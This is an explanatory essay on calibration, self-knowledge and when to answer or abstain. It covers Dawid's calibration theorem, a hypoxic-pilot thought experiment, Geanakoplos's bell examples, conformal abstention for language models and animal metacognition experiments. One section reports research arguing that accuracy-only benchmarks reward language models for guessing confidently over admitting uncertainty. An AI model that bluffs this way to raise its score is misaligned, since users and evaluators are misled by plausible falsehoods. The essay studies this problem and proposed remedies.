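Dawid thought she should raise it anyway. A hospital uses a diagnostic computer program only as long as it seems to work, and changes or discards it when its predictions conflict with the facts. He held that a forecaster should treat her own probabilities in the same tentative way, and admitted that this shook his confidence in coherence as a general theory of rationality. Kadane replied that a complete set of probabilities would already include a response to every possible record, which no human could write out, and that no finite record settles what happens in the long run. His reply makes the theorem less troubling as a description of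 people, but it doesn't undermine Dawid's advice, because people whose probabilities are only partly worked out have even more reason to look at their records.

Dawid left open whether some coherent set of probabilities could correct itself, without the forecaster adjusting it from outside. Oakes (1985) proved that none can. A coherent forecaster's next probability depends only on what has happened so far, so Nature can use the strategy described above and make it rain exactly when the probability is below 50%. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this only by randomizing its forecasts.

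A coherent person can more easily doubt her calibration if nobody tells her the results. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without feedback she expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent. Suppose Edith gives 60% to each of a thousand dates from one register. She is unsure how well she learned it, and thinks it equally likely that she remembers 80% of the dates or only 40%. Her confidence in each date is reasonable, since 60% is the average of the two. But she is also sure that she will get close to 80% or close to 40% of them right, not close to 60%. If someone told her each result as she went along, she would soon find out which, and would adjust her confidence.

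Being certain that one is calibrated is therefore no evidence that one is, and a coherent forecaster can be certain of it without having checked. Useful evidence comes from how one's answers have turned out, or from the condition in which one produced them.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Dawid's advice to treat one's own probabilities like an outside system closely resembles an idea in philosophy. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, examines it through a case adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga. A cargo pilot is flying from London to Philadelphia when her employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She thinks the two answers are equally likely. She then reads the dials, which she knows must strongly support one answer or the other, reasons about them, and becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then calls to say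 that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. Pilots with hypoxia do no better than chance at evaluating such readings, although everything seems normal to them. Ground control is mistaken about the hypoxia, and the pilot has reasoned correctly, but she has every reason to trust the warning.

Many philosophers think that her confidence should go back to about 50%. It is hard to explain why, because the warning isn't about fuel. Before take-off, she would have agreed that such readings make it very likely she has enough fuel, and that a lack of oxygen in her brain doesn't affect how much is in the tank. So by the usual rule for revising probabilities, she should ignore the warning.

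The Brier score shows what is at stake. Suppose the answer that the dials support is right 95% of the time.

| What the pilot does | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Reads the dials correctly and is 95% confident | 0.0475 |
| Goes back to 50% | 0.25 |
| Reads them no better than a coin toss and is 95% confident | 0.4525 |

Before take-off, she would prefer always to have the confidence the dials support, since this has the lowest penalty. But a pilot with hypoxia can't carry out that plan. If she tries, she will end up in the bottom row without noticing, which is worse than going back to 50%.

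*Instrumentalism* is the proposal that she treat her own reasoning as an instrument with a known error rate, like a thermometer. Let *c* be her confidence in a claim before the reading. Let *r* be the instrument's reliability, meaning the chance that it indicates the right answer, whichever answer is right. If the instrument indicates that the claim is true, Bayes's theorem gives her new confidence:

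*cr* / (*cr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*))

If *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.95, the result is 95%. If *r* is 0.5, the result is always *c*, so a useless instrument doesn't change her confidence. Someone who was 80% confident that a wall was red before seeing it, and then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance, should go back to 80%, not 50%. The formula also covers less reliable warnings. If four in five such warnings are correct, the chance that the pilot got the right answer from the dials is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59, so she should be 59% confident that she has enough fuel.

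Some philosophers object that this leads to a regress, because she would need another instrument to work out what follows from the reading of her own reasoning. Schoenfield isn't worried by this, since an instrumentalist can apply the model to complicated reasoning without claiming that every inference is a reading of an instrument. Her own objection concerns what the instrument is supposed to measure. If the warning makes the pilot doubt her view of *what the dials support*, then that is what her reasoning must have been measuring. The objection runs:

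1. A useless instrument leaves a person where she started. So if the pilot should be 50% confident after the warning that the dials support "enough fuel", she must have been 50% confident of this before she began to reason.
2. A person's confidence in a claim should be the average of the levels that her evidence might support, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If the dials support either 95% or 5%, and she thinks these equally likely, her confidence given the dials alone should be 50%.
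3. So the dials alone support neither answer. But the story assumed that they strongly support one of them.
4. An instrumentalist may reply that the dials support an answer only when combined with her reading of them. But what she concluded from them was that *the dials* support "enough fuel". If she has followed the argument, she thinks this is false, so she could never honestly have concluded it.

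According to Schoenfield, the trouble arises because rationality is both what the instrument measures and what sets the rules for using it. An ordinary thermometer doesn't have this problem, because temperature doesn't set the rules for using a thermometer.

Her alternative still treats reasoning as an instrument, but one that measures what the pilot thinks on reflection. It separates the pilot's *instantaneous* confidence, which she would report if she had five seconds to answer, from her *reflective* confidence, which she would report after careful thought. Before reasoning, the pilot's instantaneous confidence is 50%, and she expects that careful thought would lead her to the right answer. Normally she trusts the result of her reasoning. When she hears about the hypoxia, she stops trusting it and goes back to 50%. She is uncertain only about what she would conclude and whether that conclusion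 would be any good, never about what it is rational to believe.

Schoenfield offers this as a sketch of how people actually respond to such warnings, and doesn't claim that it describes an ideally rational being. One drawback is that a person's reflective confidence won't follow the usual rule of revision. She compares this confidence to the opinions someone would have after reading every piece of paper within arm's reach. Those opinions change when somebody moves the newspaper, even if the person has learned nothing. Hypoxia similarly puts the results of clear thinking out of reach.

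On either version, the pilot has to represent something about herself. The warning is about her brain, and it matters for the fuel only because she formed her opinion about the fuel by reasoning during those minutes. A simpler machine could follow a rule such as "if ground control reports hypoxia, set the fuel estimate to 50%", and it would do as well as she does on fuel. But someone would have to write a rule for every kind of warning and every opinion it might affect. The pilot can apply the warning to whatever she worked out while she was short of oxygen, including her arrival time and the weather over Denver, and leave alone what she had worked out on the ground. The trained hesitation that Henderson and Horgan describe in their biologist wouldn't help her, because nothing feels wrong.

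### When information does harm

A reasoner can also lose by failing to notice its own ignorance, even if its brain is working normally and nobody sends a warning. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, Geanakoplos (2021) contrasts Sherlock Holmes, who drew a conclusion from a dog *not* barking, with Dr Watson, who takes signals at face value and often fails to notice when nothing happens.

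One of his examples has three possible states, *a*, *b* and *c*, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. We can illustrate these with two bells. Only the left bell rings in *a*, both ring in *b*, and only the right bell rings in *c*. An agent like Watson notices any bell that rings but never notices that a bell is silent. In *a* it hears the left bell and rules out *c*, but it still considers *b* possible because it doesn't notice the right bell's silence. In *c* it likewise rules out only *a*. In *b* it hears both bells and knows the state.

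Someone offers a bet that pays 1 if exactly one bell rings and loses 1 if both do. (Geanakoplos's own bet has the opposite payoffs.) If the agent decides before listening, its expected gain is 2/7 + 2/7 − 3/7 = 1/7, so it bets. The calculation is different if it decides after listening.

| State | States it considers possible | Probability it gives to *b* | Expected value of the bet | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
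| *a* | *a*, *b* | 3/5 | 2/5 − 3/5 = −1/5 | Declines |
| *b* | *b* | 1 | −1 | Declines |
| *c* | *b*, *c* | 3/5 | 2/5 − 3/5 = −1/5 | Declines |

Once informed, the agent never bets, so it gains nothing. The information leaves it 1/7 worse off on average, even though everything it learned was true. With Geanakoplos's payoffs, the uninformed agent declines the bet and breaks even, while the informed agent always bets and loses 1/7 on average.

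Positive introspection holds in this example. In *a*, the agent knows that the state isn't *c*. It would also know this in *b*, the only other state it considers possible, so it knows that it knows. Negative introspection fails, as it did for the man who notices phone calls but pays no attention to silence. In *a*, the agent doesn't know that both bells have rung. But it can't rule out *b*, where it would know this, so it doesn't know that it doesn't know.

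If the agent could notice its own ignorance, it would avoid the loss. It would reason that if both bells had rung, it would know. Since it doesn't know, it would conclude that only one has rung. It would then bet in *a* and *c*, decline in *b*, and gain 4/7 on average.

| Agent | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Hears nothing | 1/7 |
| Hears bells but doesn't notice its own ignorance | 0 |
| Hears bells and notices its own ignorance | 4/7 |

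The agent that doesn't notice its own ignorance is 60% confident that both bells have rung whenever only one has, and 100% confident whenever both have. Its discrimination is therefore perfect, with a refinement score of 0, but its calibration is terrible, because the outcome it considers 60% likely never happens. Its Brier score is 4/7 × 0.6², or about 0.21, which is better than the 0.24 it would get by saying 3/7 every time. It still makes a worse decision about this bet than it would by saying 3/7, because the decision depends on whether its confidence is above or below 50%. Someone who kept a tally of its forecasts would soon learn to read "60%" as "0%". With self-access, the agent could make this correction itself without a tally, because its own uncertainty is conclusive evidence that only one bell rang.

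Dawid's theorem doesn't apply to this agent. In his model, a forecaster knows each day what her own forecast is, so the failure can't arise. Before listening, the agent gives *b* a probability of 3/7, or about 43%, but its confidence in *b* is sure to rise. An agent that knew this about itself could not coherently stay at 43%. *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets (Extended Abstract)* (2019) relates such cases to *dynamic inconsistency*, in which the choice that looks best in advance differs from the one that looks best later. The paper also notes that research on these agents has usually assumed that they take their information at face value and apply Bayes's rule to it. The loss here depends heavily on that assumption, because an agent that had learned to distrust its own 60% would avoid it.

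Some failures of negative introspection are harmless. Another of Geanakoplos's examples has two equally likely states, *a* and *b*. The agent recognises *a* when it occurs, but in *b* it considers both states possible. A bet pays 1 in *a* and loses 2 in *b*. The agent would decline the bet without information, but with it the agent bets in *a*, declines in *b*, and gains 1/2 on average, even though in *b* it doesn't know that it doesn't know the state is *a*.

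The two examples differ in whether the agent's information is *nested*, meaning that if two of the sets of states it might consider possible overlap, one contains the other. With the bells, {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} overlap at *b*, but neither contains the other. Geanakoplos shows that nesting can represent memory that always works in the same order, so that anyone who remembers a later report also remembers the earlier ones. He proves that if an agent never rules out the true state, satisfies positive introspection and has nested information, extra information can't lower its average gain in any decision. If one of these conditions fails, extra information lowers the agent's average gain in some decision.

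Positive introspection also matters. In a third example with three equally likely states, an agent rules out *a* when the state is *b*, but rules out nothing when the state is *a* or *c*. In *b*, it knows that the state isn't *a* but doesn't know that it knows this. Suppose it is offered a bet that loses 2 in *a* or *b* and pays 3 in *c*. It accepts only in *b*, where the bet loses, so it loses 2/3 on average. Without information, it would have declined the bet.

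An agent that never rules out the truth and satisfies both positive and negative introspection sorts the possible states into separate groups and always knows which group contains the actual state. Economists call this a *partition*, and their standard models assume it. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) finds that without negative introspection, the order in which people draw inferences can matter when they honestly tell one another everything they know. This effect disappears if each person has a partition.

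Das (2023) argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that, on some views of evidence, a perfectly rational person can be in Watson's position, so his losses need not be due to inattention, even though he could have listened for silence. Suppose such a person is about to look at a wall and smell it, and is 99% confident that it is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is a white sandalwood wall under red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is a red wall of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. She knows that at most one of these tricks is being used.

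Das assumes that when people really see that a wall is red, their evidence includes the fact that it is red, and that evidence never includes falsehoods. If the wall is both red and sandalwood, her confidence that it is both should rise to 100%. If it is white, she still smells that it is sandalwood, which rules out the perfume, and her confidence should rise to about 99.5%. It should rise to the same level if the wood is ordinary. So she knows in advance that her confidence will go up whatever the wall is like. Suppose she must choose between 0.9925 for certain and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is both red and sandalwood. Before looking, she values the bet at 0.99 and prefers the certain payment. After looking, she will value it at about 0.995 or more and prefer the bet. By her current estimate, waiting would lose her 0.0025, so she should choose before she looks, even though looking is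 free.

Defenders of free information can reject Das's assumption about evidence. If the observer's evidence is only that the wall *looks* red and *smells* of sandalwood, it is the same in all three cases, and her confidence should stay at 99%. But if Das is right about evidence, self-access can't help her as it would help the agent with the bells. That agent is in a different state when one bell rings than when both do, and needs only to notice which state it is in. A white wall under red light looks exactly like a red one, so however carefully the observer examined her own mind, she would find no sign that her evidence was weaker than it seemed.

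## When to answer and when to abstain

The agent with the bells did badly because its confidence fell on the wrong side of 50%, the level at which a bet to win or lose 1 becomes worth taking. The level changes with the stakes. Answering a question is also a bet, and a short calculation shows how confident a responder should be before answering.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and abstaining earns 0. If a responder's confidence in its best answer is *p*, giving that answer earns on average

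*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is above 0 when *p*(1 + *c*) is greater than *c*. So the responder should answer only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

| Points lost by a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything above 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, Frank should give the fifty answers he is 90% confident in and abstain on the other fifty. Edith, who is 70% confident in every answer, should abstain on every question.

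The rule applies to abstaining from an answer, which is different from withholding judgement. A quiz contestant who loses nothing by being wrong should name a year even if she is only 5% confident in it, and she may still withhold judgement about the date as she answers.

The rule comes from engineering. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that sort inputs, such as printed letters, into classes but may reject an input rather than classify it. The best policy is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with this way of setting up the problem.

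Chow also showed that a system's error rate can be calculated from how often it rejects. When the threshold rises past 50%, Frank drops fifty of his 100 answers, half of which are wrong, so he makes 25 fewer mistakes. When it rises past 90%, he drops the other fifty, a tenth of which are wrong, and makes 5 fewer. He must therefore have made 30 mistakes to begin with, and we can work this out without checking any dates. The calculation depends on Frank being perfectly calibrated.

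Some miscalibration can be harmless under the threshold rule, because overconfidence lowers the score only when it moves an answer across the threshold. Greta is 10 percentage points more confident than Frank in every answer. With a threshold of 75%, she answers the same questions he does and gets the same score. But if a wrong answer loses 1.25 points, the threshold is about 56%, and she gives fifty answers that Frank would withhold. Only half of them are right, so she loses about 6 points on them overall.

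### When wrong answers cost nothing

If *c* is 0, so is the threshold, and any answer with some chance of being right beats silence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why language models keep producing plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations", even after developers have trained them not to. Their argument runs:

1. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".
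2. On such a test, whatever a model's beliefs about the answer, some guess has a better expected score than abstaining.
3. So a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.
4. Developers want high scores, so they end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues support the first step by looking at ten popular tests. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains a falsehood.

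A companion page, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below show the example's figures scored under the threshold rule.

| Model (2025) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 if errors cost 0 | Points per 100 if errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
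| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, though it makes nearly three times as many mistakes as the other model. It would lose its lead if graders deducted even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer. If they deducted as much for a wrong answer as they gave for a right one, both models would score lower than a program that printed "I don't know" every time.

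Step 4 is the least certain, because it is about how developers behave. There is some evidence that scoring matters when a model trains on it directly. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe an earlier experiment in which they trained small and medium-sized models under two schemes. One rewarded only right answers, and the other also penalised wrong ones. The models trained with penalties did better in all six comparisons when both groups were scored with penalties. The experiment doesn't show how much public leaderboards influence the training of commercial models, whose developers also have to satisfy paying customers.

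Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. An instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the threshold rule in reverse, starting from the threshold and working out the cost. For *t* = 75% the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

School examiners have long used penalties of this kind. With five options, a loss of a quarter of a point per mistake makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. Kalai and colleagues add that test designers should announce the penalty and build it into the tests that developers already care about, instead of creating more specialised tests of hallucination. If the penalty is public, a model does best on every test by answering exactly when its confidence is above the stated threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model will do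 better on some tests and a bold one on others, and no model can be best on all of them. Whether models follow such an instruction is an empirical question.

### Answering fewer questions to make fewer mistakes

Engineers use two numbers to describe a system that can abstain. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Frank can have 100% coverage with a risk of 30%, or 50% coverage with a risk of 10%. Edith is equally confident in every answer, so she can only have 100% coverage with a risk of 30%, or no coverage. A calibrated responder can tell whether its answers meet the threshold, but it needs discrimination to lower its risk by answering less.

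The main experiment by Terven and colleagues separates the two. They had Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized language model with freely available weights, answer 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They compared ways of deciding which answers to release, with thresholds of 65% and 85%. For a simple filter, they asked the model whether each of its answers was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as a score. They then used 500 other questions with known answers to convert these scores into calibrated probabilities. The alternative was a "selector", a version of the same model trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict which answers were right.

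| Method | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Simple filter, also fitted to the 8,000 graded answers | 20.1% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector answers more questions and makes fewer mistakes on them. The middle row shows that the extra graded answers weren't enough by themselves. Using them to recalibrate the old score only stretches or squeezes its scale and leaves the answers in the same order. The selector changes the order, ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one about 85% of the time, compared with about 78% for the old score.

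### Choosing the threshold from graded questions

The threshold rule needs a probability, and many scores aren't probabilities. For example, a score might be the number of times a model's answer matches the original when it is asked the same question ten more times. Eight matches out of ten doesn't mean the original answer has an 80% chance of being right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) shows how to set a threshold on any such score using *held-out* questions, which have known answers and weren't used to train the model.

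Suppose a developer has 99 held-out questions and wants the system to give wrong answers to at most 10% of all the questions it receives. The method picks the lowest threshold at which the system answers no more than 9 of the 99 wrongly. In general, with *n* held-out questions and a target of α, it requires

(number answered wrongly + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 treats the next question as if the system were sure to get it wrong. The proof that this works is short:

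1. Imagine adding the new question to the 99 and choosing the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most 10 of the 100 wrongly.
2. If the new question is no different in kind from the others, it is no more likely than they are to be one of those 10. So its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most 10%.
3. The developer's actual threshold allows at most 9 mistakes among the 99, so there are at most 10 among the 100 even if the new answer is wrong. It is therefore at least as high as the imagined threshold.
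4. Raising a threshold can turn a wrong answer into silence but can't create a new wrong answer. So the chance is still at most 10%.

Step 2 assumes that the questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of held-out questions the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets through too many mistakes.

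Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemini Pro with a 10% target and 3,200 held-out questions from a set of puzzles about people's timetables. With a threshold on the number of matching answers, the model answered 6.5% of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 11%. A threshold on the probability that the model gave to its own wording did worse on both measures, with 8.4% wrong and 22% abstentions. Neither score can identify a wrong answer that the model gives every time with complete confidence.

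The guarantee limits the share of *all* questions that the system answers wrongly, but a reader sees only the answers and needs to know what share of them are wrong. A system that answered one question in ten, and always wrongly, would meet a 10% target even though every answer the reader saw was wrong.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, target this number. They fix the share of questions that the system will answer, estimate what share of its right answers pass the threshold, and combine these with its overall accuracy using Bayes's theorem. For Frank, 45 of 70 right answers pass, 70% of all his answers are right, and he gives half of them, so the proportion right among those he gives is (45/70 × 0.7)/0.5, or 90%. In their tests on six sets of questions, an average of 75% of the released answers were right. Their formula treats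 the accuracy on the held-out questions as the system's true accuracy. With 100 held-out questions the two could easily differ by several percentage points, so the result is closer to a good estimate than a strict guarantee.

A strict guarantee is difficult because step 4 of the proof no longer holds. Suppose a system gives three answers and only the one with the highest score is wrong. Its error rate is one in three, but raising the threshold until only that answer remains increases the rate to 100%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves a weaker guarantee for such cases. The allowance it adds for error depends on how far the chosen threshold would move if a single held-out question were removed. A score that ranks answers well should keep this movement small.

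Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that the allowance grows when a system rarely answers. Converting it to an error rate among the answers given means dividing it by the coverage, so an allowance of 1 percentage point becomes 10 for a system that answers a tenth of its questions. They also construct a case in which an earlier method, which accepted as many answers as the held-out data seemed to permit, exceeds its target.

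Their remedy is to start from a threshold already known to be safe and lower it only a little. Suppose the target error rate is 25%, and at the safe threshold the system answers about 500 of 1,000 held-out questions and gets about 50 wrong. The method may then consider up to 100 more answers, because even if all of them were wrong, there would be 150 mistakes in 600 answers, which is exactly 25%. The developer needs separate data to establish that the starting threshold is safe, and if the error rate there is already close to the target, the method can add few answers or none.

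None of these guarantees holds if the kind of question changes. Terven and colleagues, whose filters carry no such guarantee, trained and calibrated a selector on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to questions from another collection, NQ-Open. At the 65% threshold, only about 54% of the answers it released were right. Averaged over both thresholds, the system scored slightly worse than it would have by never answering. This was partly because the automatic grader had rejected some right answers for their wording. After a human reviewer partly checked the grading, the selector's score was too close to the score for never answering to tell which was better.

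### What a missing signal costs the reader

Suppose a reader gains 1 point by acting on a right answer and loses 3 by acting on a wrong one. She receives Frank's 100 answers, 70 of which are right. If he leaves out his confidence levels and she acts on every answer, she gets 70 − 3 × 30 = −20. If he includes them, she can act only on the 50 answers marked "90%", 45 of which are right, and get 45 − 3 × 5 = +30.

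The missing levels therefore lower her score by 50 points if she trusts him. If she knows that he is right only 70% of the time, she will ignore him because that is below her threshold of 75%, and the missing levels then lower her score by 30 points. She can't use 45 right answers because she can't tell them from the rest.

How much the levels are worth depends on her stakes.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Acts on all 100 | Acts on the fifty marked "90%" | Value of knowing the levels |
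|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| 3 | −20 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | −200 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the difference between her best score with the levels and her best score without them, given that she may also ignore every answer and get 0. The levels add nothing for someone who would act on every answer anyway, or for someone who wouldn't act even at 90%. They help most, adding about 33 points, when a wrong answer loses 2⅓ points. Her threshold is then 70%, so without the levels, trusting Frank and ignoring him would be equally good.

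Frank could instead decide for the reader and give only the fifty answers he is surer of. This serves a reader who loses 3 points for each mistake just as well. But a reader who loses only half a point would score 42.5 from those fifty answers and 55 from the full hundred. A responder that abstains has to guess or be told how much a mistake matters to its readers. If it states its confidence instead, each reader can apply her own threshold.

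### What the rule requires of the reasoner

To follow the threshold rule, a reasoner needs a well-placed threshold and a score that distinguishes, to some degree, its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Someone else can set the threshold, as developers do in conformal abstention. Whether the rule requires self-access therefore depends on whether the score already counts as a representation of the reasoner's own knowledge.

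Frank's 90% is a degree of belief about when Reed married, and he can compare it with 75% without representing himself. The simple filter in the experiment by Terven and colleagues doesn't require self-representation either, although it looks more like self-assessment because the model evaluates its own answer. The question "Is it true that Reed married in 1742?" is about Reed, and a model can consider it without knowing whose answer it is. Terven and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers used one model's trained estimates of uncertainty to score a different model's answers. If a score works equally well on another model's answers, it is hardly a representation of the first model's own knowledge.

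Counting matching answers is different, because the count is a fact about the system, not about Reed. But a program outside the model collects the answers and applies the threshold, and the model may never receive the result. In Agolli's terms, the whole system uses information about its own reliability, although the model need not have that information when it assesses itself.

Ben does well enough when the penalty is fixed, provided that dates come to his mind only when his chance of being right is above the threshold. He does worse if the penalty varies. If a quizmaster announces that wrong answers carry no penalty, he should start guessing, and if she announces that they lose 9 points, he may need to hold back some dates that do come to mind. To adapt in this way, a reasoner needs a confidence it can compare with whatever threshold the question sets. Ben lacks such a confidence, but on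 Roush's account of belief, having one still doesn't require a belief about oneself.

The selector's score stopped being reliable when the questions changed. It kept applying probabilities fitted to the earlier questions, and its procedure had no way to detect the change. A developer could have corrected it from outside with a fresh set of graded questions. To make the correction alone, a reasoner would have to treat its own confidence as a reading that might be wrong, as the pilot does when ground control warns her about her oxygen.

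## Evidence from animals, young children and blindsight

Animals and babies can abstain even though they can't say "I don't know". In an *opt-out test*, the subject is given a task that is harder on some trials than on others, and on most trials it can decline the task for a small but certain reward. Declining makes sense whenever the chance of success is below a threshold, as it does for a quiz contestant who loses points for mistakes.

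A subject that declines hard trials more often than easy ones may have learned which stimuli tend to bring less reward. Researchers therefore add forced trials, on which the subject can't decline, and compare its accuracy on these with its accuracy on the trials it chose to take. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, trace this comparison to a 1999 paper by Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth.

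Suppose a monkey must pick out a picture it saw earlier from among four, and has forgotten the picture on half the trials. When it has to answer, it gets all the remembered pictures right and a quarter of the forgotten ones by guessing, or 62.5% overall. When it may decline, it will still get 62.5% of its answers right if it declines at random, but 100% if it declines exactly when it has forgotten. Higher accuracy when it may decline therefore suggests that declining depends on something that varies with the monkey's memory, even if all the trials look equally hard to an observer.

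### A dolphin, some monkeys and eight rats

The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues published the first such experiment in 1995, on a bottlenosed dolphin called Natua. Natua heard a tone of 2,100 Hz in half the trials and a lower tone, between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz, in the other half (Smith et al., 2019). He could press one paddle for "high", another for "low", or a third to replace the trial with an easy one at 1,200 Hz. He rarely used the third paddle after very low tones, but used it more and more as the tones approached 2,100 Hz. People given the same task behaved in almost the same way.

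Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment tested memory in rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a picture on a touch screen, waited 12.5 to 200 seconds, and then had to pick it out from a set of distracters. On two thirds of the trials, after the wait but before the test pictures appeared, the monkey could choose to take the test or decline it. A correct answer earned a peanut, and declining earned a less popular food pellet. On the remaining third, the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys declined more often after long waits, and they were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they were forced to take. When Hampton left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined nearly every time.

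Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted this design for rats in 2007. A rat heard a noise and was to press one lever if it was short (2 to 3.62 seconds) and another if it was long (4.42 to 8 seconds). A right answer earned six pellets, a wrong answer none, and declining the test three. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, reports that the rats declined more often when the noise's length was close to the middle of the range. Their accuracy also fell as the task got harder, and it fell further on tests they were forced to take than on tests they chose to take.

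The rats varied widely around these averages. *Metacognition in the rat* (2022), a critical essay with the same title as Foote and Crystal's paper, points out that five of the eight never declined. Those five may still have sensed their own uncertainty. With two levers, a blind guess earns three pellets on average, exactly as many as declining, so a rat that wanted as much food as possible had nothing to gain by declining.

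The other three rats are more puzzling. According to *Metacognition in the rat*, one of them declined 70% of the hardest tests but also 40% of the easiest, although it got more than 95% of easy tests right when it could not decline. The essay suggests that these rats had learned to sort noises into short, medium and long, and to decline after a medium one. A rat might occasionally mistake a short noise for a medium one and decline, but hardly ever mistake it for a long one.

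### Explanations that need no thought about knowledge

Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, describes three such deflationary explanations. An animal may have learned to decline in response to particular stimuli, as Natua would have if he had found that he was seldom rewarded for judging tones just below 2,100 Hz. It may have learned to respond to its own behaviour. Natua wavered between the paddles on difficult trials, and he could have learned to press the third one whenever he did. Or its responses may compete, so that when neither "high" nor "low" attracts the animal strongly, it presses the third paddle by default.

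Cues of the first two kinds are public, meaning that an observer could use them as well as the animal can. Hampton contrasts two questions that a psychologist might be asked. If a friend asks whether she could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, he can judge that about as well as she can. If a colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to search her memory, and nobody else can do that for her. Hampton looks for evidence that animals can do something like this memory search.

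Researchers have designed several tests to exclude the public explanations. In one by Smith's group, monkeys saw a list of four random shapes and then had to say whether another shape came from the list. They remembered the middle items worst and declined those tests most, though nothing about the shape on the screen revealed its place in the list. In another, by Nate Kornell and colleagues, monkeys answered first and then bet many or few tokens on having been right, before learning the result. They bet more after right answers, and continued to do so when the task changed from perception to memory. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter let apes and children look into a set of tubes before choosing the one that contained a reward. They looked more often when they hadn't seen where the experimenter put it. Hampton assesses what each design excludes:

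| Experiment | Learned stimuli? | Own behaviour? | Competing responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys, lists of shapes | Excluded | Possible | Possible |
| Apes and monkeys, tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Monkeys, bets after answering | Excluded | Possible | Excluded |
| Rats, noises | Possible | Unlikely | Excluded |
| Monkeys, declining before the test | Excluded | Unlikely | Excluded |

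The monkeys may have used their own behaviour as a cue when betting, because they take longer over answers they get wrong and could bet less after a slow response. Call also tested the competing-responses explanation of the tubes task by offering a better reward. On this explanation, an ape that knows where the food is doesn't look because it feels too strong a pull towards the food. A better reward should therefore make apes look less, but they looked more.

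Hampton's own experiment holds up best, and he tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation of its results. But in 2008 Smith and three colleagues, who believed that some animals have metacognition, published a simple model that can produce both of its standard signs without any metacognition. In the model, a noise produces an impression of its length. The further that impression is from the middle of the range, the stronger the tendency to answer "short" or "long". Past rewards create a weak, constant tendency to decline, and the strongest tendency determines the response.

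An invented example shows how this creates a gap in accuracy between chosen and forced trials. Suppose the dividing line between "short" and "long" is 4 seconds, and a noise of 4.4 seconds is equally likely to seem 3.4, 3.9, 4.4, 4.9 or 5.4 seconds long. A rat that must answer will say "long" in three of the five cases, so it will be right 60% of the time. Now suppose the rat can decline, and does so whenever the noise seems between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds long. It then answers only when the noise seems 3.4, 4.9 or 5.4 seconds long, and is right in two of those three cases, or 67% of the time. With a noise of 8 seconds and errors of the same size, it never declines and is always right. The gap therefore appears only when the task is hard, as in the real data, even though the rat represents nothing except the length of the noise.

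Crystal accepts that this model explains his own results, and he and Foote extend it to Hampton's monkeys. Seeing a picture leaves a memory trace that fades with time, and the monkey declines the test when its tendency to respond from the trace is weaker than its tendency to press the decline button. If no picture was shown, there is no trace, so the model also predicts that the monkeys will decline.

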